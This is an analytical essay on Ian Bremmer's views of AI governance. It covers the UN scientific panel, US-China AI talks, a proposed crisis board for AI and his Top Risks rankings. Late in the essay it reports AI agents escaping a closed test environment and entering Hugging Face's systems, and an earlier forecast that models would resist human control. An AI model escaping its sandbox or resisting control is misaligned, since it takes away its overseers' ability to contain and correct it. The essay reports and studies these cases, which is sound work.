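The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026). eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports that its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chair the panel. In a preliminary report published on July 1, 2026, the panel concluded that no one can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

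Five days later the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members alongside companies, academics and civil society. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put building capacity first, while most others put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked mainly about adoption and growth. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but currently has no mandate to meet after that.

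The panel found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate it multiplies by roughly three to eight in a year, so newer agents will far surpass those described in each annual report. The panel will publish shorter briefs in between, but the topics announced so far are the environment, child safety and how well governance tools work. The advisory body had also wanted special reports whenever a serious new risk emerged, and those would do more to keep the panel's work current.

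Some of the panel's findings go out of date more slowly. It found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, and a government could plan around those figures for some time. The lack of access is a bigger problem, and a panel of volunteers cannot solve it by writing faster. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants complained that outsiders see little of how the leading laboratories manage risk beyond what the laboratories choose to publish.

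Agreement on the facts doesn't produce action either. Bremmer credits the IPCC with ending serious debate over whether to address climate change, but in the same article he laments that climate summits have failed to spur concrete action. The AI panel's chairs have declined to recommend policies because they think this would politicise the evidence. They may be right, but this leaves the harder task of choosing policies to others. Governments now lack decisions more than they lack reports. AI already has a second assessment of this kind, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which Bengio also chairs and to which more than 100 experts contributed.

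### Arms control between the United States and China

Bremmer and Suleyman proposed an arrangement modelled on the Cold War for the two leading AI powers. Washington and Beijing would accept limits that a third party would propose and police, with monitoring of advanced chips and data centres. Hardware is the sensible place to start because the data centres that train frontier models are enormous and only a few companies can make the chips, whereas a trained model can be carried on a hard drive.

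However, *The AI power paradox* acknowledges that a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Controls on hardware can therefore slow the development of new models but do little to stop people from running copies of existing ones.

Bremmer and Suleyman also never name the third party. The Cold War offers little precedent, because the superpowers never let an outsider police their arsenals. They watched each other by satellite and later sent their own inspectors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked countries without nuclear weapons. It is hard to think of anyone both Washington and Beijing would let into their data centres. The same chips can train a medical model or a military one, so an inspector would need to know what was running on them, information that is among the most valuable commercial secrets.

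Bremmer saw no progress between the United States and China in early 2026. At Davos in January, he warned that their relations over AI could lead to an "AI Cuban missile crisis type moment", according to GZERO Media. At the Munich Security Conference in February, he said there was "literally zero trust" between them, no governance framework and no coordination, according to GZERO Media's *The US–China AI space has “Zero Trust”* (2026).

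Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact between the two countries could work without trust if they shared warning signs and had enforceable brakes. This is persuasive, since inspections are mainly useful between countries that don't trust each other. But each side would need to be confident that it could catch the other cheating, and no inspection system for AI yet exists to provide that confidence.

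In September the two governments did begin to talk about AI. Their negotiators discussed it during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On September 25, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. But the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

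Three days later, in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), Bremmer explained why the two countries still appeared to be heading for confrontation. But the agreement was better than he had predicted. In 2023 he told PBS that it would probably take "a few slaps in the face", meaning crises caused by AI, before the United States and China saw how closely they had to work together. They agreed to an AI version of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, without first having had a crisis of that kind.

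The two governments have agreed to little else. The published terms include no limits on chips or data centres and no inspections. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under development in mid-November and that the governments planned to exchange good practice in testing models. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

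Meanwhile, both countries have been recruiting partners. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, including the EU. In *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), Bremmer called it "good" and "overdue", but he doubted it was wise to tie it to a choice between American and Chinese technology. He argued that governments already worry about depending on the United States and that Trump's policies may not last. According to Tanner and colleagues, after Washington put a hold on a new Anthropic model that summer, many signatories were seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

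Pax Silica covers the same hardware that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a neutral party to monitor. But one side is organising that hardware for its own security, which makes a shared inspection system less likely.

China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. China presents it as a way to help other countries build their own AI. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western countries had joined, and described the organization as concerned more with appearances than with clear commitments. Some feared that the two clubs together would deepen the world's division into two AI camps.

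### A board for AI crises

The Geotechnology Stability Board is the most original of the three proposals and the furthest from being built. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a technical body, backed by national regulators, that would pool expertise, head off AI crises and respond to those it couldn't prevent. It would deal directly with the largest AI companies. It would also govern open-weight models, with clear authority to take down any "extremely dangerous" one that someone uploaded or to direct national authorities to do so.

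Suppose a small company uploads such a model to a public hosting site at nine in the morning. By noon, researchers have found that it gives reliable instructions for making a dangerous virus, but people in forty countries have already downloaded 10,000 copies, and some have put it on file-sharing networks.

The board could order the hosting site to delete the model and tell cloud companies to stop running it for customers, which would help a great deal if the model were too large for an ordinary computer. It could also warn firms that make DNA to order to watch for suspicious requests. Suppose all this goes very well and removes 99 percent of the copies.

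That leaves 100 copies, each as good as the original, and anyone who has one can make thousands more overnight. People can also alter the model and rename it so that automatic searches miss it. The board would have gained time and deterred the less determined, which is worth doing, but it could not recall the model. A government can stop a bank run by guaranteeing deposits, because people who believe the guarantee leave their money in the bank, but there is no equivalent measure for a file that people already have.

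The Financial Stability Board could not do even the useful part. All its members would have to agree within hours, and the government of the country where the company was based might well object. Even if they agreed, the decision would not be binding. An American hosting site could challenge it in court, where some judges have treated computer code as protected speech, and sites in countries outside the board could keep hosting the file.

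To do what Bremmer and Suleyman want, a board would need to act within hours and without unanimity. Its members would need laws that make its orders enforceable, and would have to agree in advance on what counts as extremely dangerous. This would require a treaty or something very like one, whereas the Financial Stability Board was attractive because it didn't need one.

Banks are not members of the Financial Stability Board, and its chair may invite private firms only to particular sessions. Bremmer and Suleyman want AI companies to be much more closely involved in their proposed board, which makes the risk of regulatory capture greater than in the board they modeled it on.

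A more faithful copy might still be worth having. Its members could agree on tests for developers to run before they release a model's weights, and check whether each country enforced them. This would be slow and undramatic, but it would take effect while only the developer has the weights and their release can still be prevented.

Several existing bodies do some part of the job. The table draws mostly on Tanner and colleagues.

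| Body | Who takes part | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | A way to warn the other side | Published rules for responding |
| US pre-release scheme | Federal agencies and willing developers | An early look at some frontier models | Power to compel anyone, or any reach abroad |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, which invited AI executives to their 2026 summit | Talks on sharing information about incidents | China |
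| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, with companies and others | A forum that leaves no country out | Power to decide anything |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 leaders, UN officials and executives, including some from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic | Direct contact between governments and companies | A role in crises, since its priority is people without internet access |

The US Treasury is involved in several of these efforts. It helps lead the pre-release scheme, its secretary speaks for the US government about the talks with China, and it has a seat on the Financial Stability Board. If an American government ever wants a similar board for AI, it will have officials who know how the existing one works.

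The next opportunity may come during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. On Bremmer's analogy, the G20 is the right forum, because its leaders agreed to set up the Financial Stability Board at a summit in London in 2009. They did so after the banking system nearly collapsed, whereas Britain will be asking them to act on AI before any comparable crisis.

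## AI in the Top Risks reports and Bremmer's changing view of the danger

Every January Bremmer publishes Top Risks, a report giving his view of which dangers are close. Every edition since 2022 has included an entry on AI or on the technology companies, and that entry has fallen from second place to eighth. Over the same years Bremmer has moved towards the people who want to slow AI down. The lower ranking doesn't contradict this change, because it measures something much narrower than how dangerous AI is.

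### How Bremmer and Kupchan rank risks

Bremmer writes Top Risks with Cliff Kupchan, the chairman of Eurasia Group. They write it for investors, companies and the public (Eurasia Group, 2026). The forecast covers political risks likely to play out within a single year (Eurasia Group, *The Top Risks of 2026*, 2026). In *The 10 biggest world threats of 2023, ranked*, Bremmer said he ranks the risks by impact, imminence and likelihood, but he did not say how he weighs these criteria against each other. Each edition also lists "red herrings", popular fears that they think are overblown. In 2026 one of these was a conflict between the United States and China.

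| Edition | Rank | Title | The harm Bremmer and Kupchan expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | Technopolar world | Technology companies run digital space badly, and states fail to rein them in |
| 2023 | 3 | Weapons of mass disruption | Generative AI makes convincing falsehoods cheap, which helps demagogues and autocrats and unsettles markets |
| 2024 | 4 | Ungoverned AI | AI improves and spreads faster than governments can agree on rules |
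| 2025 | 8 | AI unbound | Governments loosen their rules while AI systems learn to act on their own |
| 2026 | 8 | AI eats its users | AI companies that need revenue exploit the people who use their chatbots |

### The forecasts for 2022 to 2025

Eurasia Group's *Technopolar world* (2022), the first of these entries, restated Bremmer's essay of the previous autumn. The new technologies it focused on were the metaverse and blockchain, and it was barely about AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a few weeks later Bremmer and Kupchan had it write the title of their next entry, which took under five seconds.

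Eurasia Group's Top Risks entry *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023) argued that once anyone can produce realistic text, pictures and video for almost nothing, there will be so much of it that most people can't tell what is true. Politicians could then run cheap armies of bots, and a faked message from an executive could set off a stock sell-off. That February, Bremmer gave The National (2023) another example, a new pandemic in which someone uses generative AI to push a huge campaign against vaccines.

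In Eurasia Group's *Ungoverned AI* (2024), Bremmer and Kupchan gave four reasons why governments would fail to respond to AI. Politics would weaken the rules to whatever governments could agree on and companies would accept. Leaders would lose interest once they had to deal with wars and the economy. Companies and states would abandon voluntary promises as the rewards for doing so grew, and the technology would move too fast for anyone to contain it. With four billion people living in countries that held elections that year, they expected AI disinformation to create political chaos on an unprecedented scale. They thought this disinformation was more likely than any other factor to cause a crisis in global democracy.

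AI's effects fell far short of the unprecedented scale forecast. GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* cites AI's distortion of politics in only three countries, Romania, South Korea and Pakistan, as support for the forecast, and concedes that the technology was still in its infancy. The reviewer, Willis Sparks, disclosed that he had worked on Top Risks for 20 years, and GZERO Media belongs to Eurasia Group, so the firm is assessing its own forecasts in these reviews.

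Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2025* (2025) made the most alarming forecast. Bremmer and Kupchan expected AI "agents" that pursue goals with little supervision, and said the most advanced models would increasingly resist human control. An agent told to make supply chains efficient might accidentally cause shortages, and several trading agents might react to one another and crash a market. They also warned of an uncontrollable AI "breakout".

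GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* calls this the hardest of the ten forecasts to evaluate, because so much AI development happens out of sight, and concludes that it "may have been a bit early". Its reasons are that China got Washington to allow chip exports and that the Communist Party can manage any disruption AI causes to its politics. These are odd reasons, because neither has much to do with the main prediction, which was that governments would regulate lightly and cooperate less. That happened in the United States, where Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, though this was easy to predict because he had promised to do it.

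### "AI eats its users"

The 2026 entry begins with the economics of AI. Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) estimated that AI-driven investment would probably pass $3 trillion by 2030, and that AI revenue would have to grow about tenfold to justify what investors were paying. Businesses were not adopting AI fast enough to provide that revenue. According to the Census Bureau, only about 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, and cheap Chinese models were competing for those customers. Some leading developers were also preparing to go public, which would increase the pressure on them to produce returns.

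Bremmer and Kupchan predicted that some companies would therefore try to extract more from ordinary users. They listed advertisements within conversations, selling access to personal data, erotica, and chatbots that ask follow-up questions only to keep people talking. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this pattern "enshittification", in which a platform attracts people with a good free product, locks them in, and then makes the product worse to extract more from them.

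Bremmer and Kupchan thought AI would follow this path faster than social media did, and do more damage, because of the relationship people have with it. People scrolling through a feed know that it is content, but someone who confides in a chatbot for months may not notice when its advice becomes a sales pitch aimed at their insecurities. They cited a survey of American high-school students in which 42 percent said that they or their friends had used AI for companionship, and 19 percent for a romantic relationship. They feared that people would lose the habit of concentrating and thinking for themselves, which democracy needs. They saw the threat as "the decline of thinking, feeling, social humans" rather than superhuman machines.

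They did not think any of this was inevitable. China's government was already restricting chatbots designed to maximise engagement, and they wrote that Xi Jinping regarded personal chatbots as "spiritual opium". They expected Washington to protect the industry instead.

The prediction about advertising came true less than two weeks after the report came out, when OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to label them and keep them from influencing the answers, whereas Bremmer and Kupchan had warned that users would have no way to tell information from paid influence. Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, promised in February to keep Claude free of advertisements. The pressure for revenue is real, but its effect on a company depends on who pays it, so Bremmer and Kupchan were right to write of "some companies".

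The evidence of harm is weaker. Students who say that they or their friends have used AI for companionship may have tried it once, or may only know someone who has. Bremmer and Kupchan also pointed to falling literacy and numeracy scores across the West. But scores on the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds fell steeply in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so something else must have started the decline.

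Another part of the prediction was that companies would experiment on hundreds of millions of people without their informed consent. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI would cause harm and that the public needed to accept this because the benefits were greater. Bremmer (2026) discussed that remark in *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price*. Governments justify cars and vaccines with the same reasoning, but Altman was weighing the harms and benefits as the head of a company that keeps much of the benefit, not as a public authority.

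Bremmer and Kupchan also described what would follow if investors lost faith in AI. Shares linked to AI had produced nearly 75 percent of the stock market's gains in 2025. A crash like the one in 2000 could cut American households' net worth by 8 percent and tip the country into recession. They were careful not to predict a crash, and at the end of August 2026 Bremmer still attributed a significant share of US growth to AI and its data centres.

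The entry missed most of the year's AI politics. The fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon had nothing to do with extracting money from users. Bremmer and Kupchan came closer to predicting it in their top-ranked entry, on Trump's "political revolution", where they warned that companies out of favour with the administration could lose federal contracts and face partial government ownership.

### What eighth place can mean

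Bremmer and Kupchan called the AI boom "the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created" in the introduction to the same report, but ranked it below China's deflation. Both judgements can be right, because the ranking is about what will happen over the coming year rather than how large the danger is.

Bremmer and Kupchan's rankings of American political division show how much a risk's rank depends on what is scheduled for that year. In 2023 they ranked it eighth, which Bremmer said "kinda means it almost didn't make the list". In 2024, with a presidential election coming, they ranked it first, although the country had not become vastly more divided in twelve months.

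Dangers with no predictable date do badly under this method. A catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year, for example, would score lower on both imminence and likelihood than a trade war that has already started. Over thirty years, though, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. A forecaster could follow the method correctly, leave the catastrophe off all thirty annual lists, and never warn anyone about that cumulative risk.

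The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* rates the severity of each risk twice, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Top Risks has no long-range ranking, but in 2024 Bremmer and Kupchan called AI a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people neglect. They wrote that it might or might not disrupt markets or geopolitics that year, but sooner or later it would.

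The five entries also describe different risks. The 2026 entry, ranked eighth, was about bad chatbot business models, and its rank doesn't show where Bremmer and Kupchan would have put an AI that escapes human control. The fall from second place to eighth is therefore no evidence that they came to think AI less dangerous. A high rank would not have shown that AI threatens humanity either. Judging that requires a probability and a time period, and Top Risks gives neither for AI catastrophe.

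### Misuse, extinction and slowing down

Bremmer's own statements are a better guide to what he thinks. In a 2023 talk on the geopolitics of AI for GZERO Media, he said he was more excited about AI than about anything since the internet, and perhaps since the semiconductor. In a television interview quoted in NewsNation's *AI going to destroy humanity?*, he dismissed the idea that "the robots are going to kill us all" and said the problem was people using AI in dangerous ways.

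In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter to the US government. On August 31 Bremmer said of those urging a slowdown, "I'm increasingly convinced that they are right", but added that this didn't mean a slowdown would happen. He cited a recent incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

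Nobody had misused those agents. Bremmer called the incident an illustration of the "paperclip problem", in which an AI pursues a single goal so relentlessly that it causes unintended harm. The name comes from a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He and Kupchan had warned of an AI breakout in January 2025 but left the idea out of their AI entry in January 2026, about half a year before the incident. It now seems fair to call the 2025 forecast "a bit early".

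It is less clear what Bremmer was agreeing to. According to GZERO Media's summary of his remarks, the employees urged the government to slow development, but Fortune (2026) reports that the letter asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" it. Someone could want those tools to exist without wanting to use them now. Bremmer has clearly moved towards the people who want a way to slow development, but he hasn't said how much slowing he favours, who would enforce it or when it should begin.

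Bremmer doubts that a slowdown will happen because he thinks political leaders lack expertise, companies won't restrain themselves, and China shows no sign of pausing. He gave much the same reasons in 2023 for calling a pause unrealistic. He still thinks a slowdown is unlikely, but he has changed his mind about whether it would be good, or at least has said for the first time that it would be.

Then, in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent. In 2024 Bremmer and Kupchan had predicted that once governments lost interest in AI, only a major crisis would revive their interest,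 but Coxon's post did much to revive it.

Bremmer might have been expected to join in, two weeks after siding with the advocates of a slowdown. His public line was cooler:

- On September 14, Bremmer (2026), in *The AI risks being ignored*, argued that the risks in the headlines may not be the ones worth worrying about.
- On September 16 he published a column on the wave of doomsday talk, Bremmer (2026), in *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*. The full headline adds that the answer depends on whom you ask and when you ask them.
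- On September 18 the description of GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026), from his series of explainers, put the view most plainly. AI "probably isn't going to end the world on its own", and the bigger risk may be that it helps people set off a catastrophe they can't control.
- On September 20 he discussed one such catastrophe, an attack with biological weapons, with the writer Annie Jacobsen in GZERO Media's *How AI could make the next global catastrophe easier* (2026).

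This is nearly the position he held in 2023. He still sees misuse as the main danger and still thinks AI itself is unlikely to cause human extinction, though "probably" is less dismissive of that risk than his joke about robots was.

Someone who fears misuse most can have reason to slow the laboratories down as well as to control who gets their models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so slowing the leaders also delays terrorists from getting the same ability and gives governments longer to prepare. Bremmer could come to support a slowdown for this reason alone, without becoming more afraid of AI acting on its own.

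In his most recent commentary, *How AI is changing what it means to be human*, from November 30, Bremmer (2026) discussed the future of work, humanity and people's relationship with technology, rather than extinction or terrorism. Its premise is that AI is advancing faster than society can adapt, and part of it continues the worry in "AI eats its users" about what chatbots do to the people who rely on them. The emphasis on speed is a change from January, when he and Kupchan wrote that AI could not live up to investors' expectations in the short term and that mass replacement of workers did not appear imminent.
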